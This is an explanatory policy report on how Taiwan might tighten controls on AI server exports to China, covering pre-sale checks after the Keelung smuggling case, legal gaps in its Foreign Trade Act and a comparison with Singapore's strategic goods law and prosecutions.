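Chinese companies can also rent servers from foreign operators, which limits how much Taiwan could slow Chinese AI development by stopping smugglers. If the rule made smuggled servers scarcer and more expensive, some companies would rent instead. They would have less control over their data, and the operator could cut them off, but their engineers could still train and run AI models.

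### Checks before the export

In July 2026, after the coastguard uncovered the Keelung case in May, the legislature's legal research bureau recommended that controls begin before the export stage. 台灣大紀元 reported that the bureau called for a system to manage transactions before they take place, to prevent goods from being rerouted through third countries. Officials could, for example, make companies register large sales of AI servers, or have certain buyers checked before the seller signs a contract.

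Such a system might have helped in the Keelung case, where customs officers had nothing to inspect until the servers reached the port. An official who checked the order beforehand could have asked how the machine room would power 130 servers and why a Chinese company was paying for them.

Nvidia already required an inspection for orders of more than eight machines, but its manager allegedly reported an inspection he had not carried out. A government system that relied on the seller's paperwork would have received the same false report. Such a system would need inspectors who did not work for the seller or share in the profits.

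An early check on foreign sales would be good at exposing shell companies, which often have no staff, building or electricity contract that fits the order. It would be less useful against a real data centre operator that later sold some of its machines. It would do little about servers that Taiwanese companies build in Mexico, unless the law covered contracts for goods that never enter Taiwan. Officials could ask a foreign data centre about its Chinese tenants before approving a sale, but the tenants can change every month.

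The ministry would probably need the legislature's help to check domestic sales. Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act covers exports, transit and the use of imported strategic goods, but it does not clearly let the ministry approve an ordinary sale between two companies in Taiwan. Officials could more easily add stricter checks on foreign buyers to their existing permit process.

Early checks would mostly burden honest companies. A Taiwanese university that ordered two servers would have to answer the same questions as a suspicious trader, unless the ministry set a minimum order size for the checks. If it copied Nvidia's threshold of eight machines, most small customers would be exempt, but smugglers could split a large order among several companies. Officials would then have to look for connections between small orders, and for that they would need a register of sales more than a permit for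 each sale.

### How Singapore controls the same trade

Singapore faces similar problems as a trading hub, and its law covers some activities that Taiwan's does not. Under its main statute, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act of 2002, the trade minister can update the list of controlled goods by order without a vote in parliament, much as Taiwan's ministry can by notice. The current list took effect on 1 December 2025, according to Legal Wires' *Strategic Goods (Control) Order 2025*. It largely follows the same international agreements as Taiwan's, so it may also miss servers that are fast at AI work but slow at 64-bit arithmetic.

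The Singaporean law covers exports and goods in transit. For some goods it also covers brokering, which means arranging a sale between two other countries, so a broker in Singapore can commit an offence even if the goods never pass through Singapore. Taiwan would need a similar rule covering AI servers to prosecute a trader in Taipei who sold Mexican-built machines to China.

Singapore inspects cargo according to risk, shares intelligence with other authorities and bans the transshipment of goods to certain countries, as two Taiwanese trade officials learned at a seminar in Japan in February 2025. Their report, *出席114年「第31屆亞洲出口管制研討會」報告* (洪 and 呂, 2025), describes these practices for strategic goods in general. Risk-based inspection makes sense for a port that handles far more containers than its officers could open, but it depends on knowing which buyers and routes to suspect.

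A first offence under the Singaporean law carries up to two years in prison, less than half of Taiwan's maximum. The fine can reach three times the value of the goods, or $1.2 million for a $400,000 server. Taiwan's ordinary maximum fine is less than a tenth of that, although its courts can raise it if the offender gained more.

Prosecutors in Singapore have also had to base charges on alleged deception. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the machines would end up. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. As in Keelung, the charges concerned what the defendants had told the sellers, and prosecutors did not have to show that the export itself was illegal.
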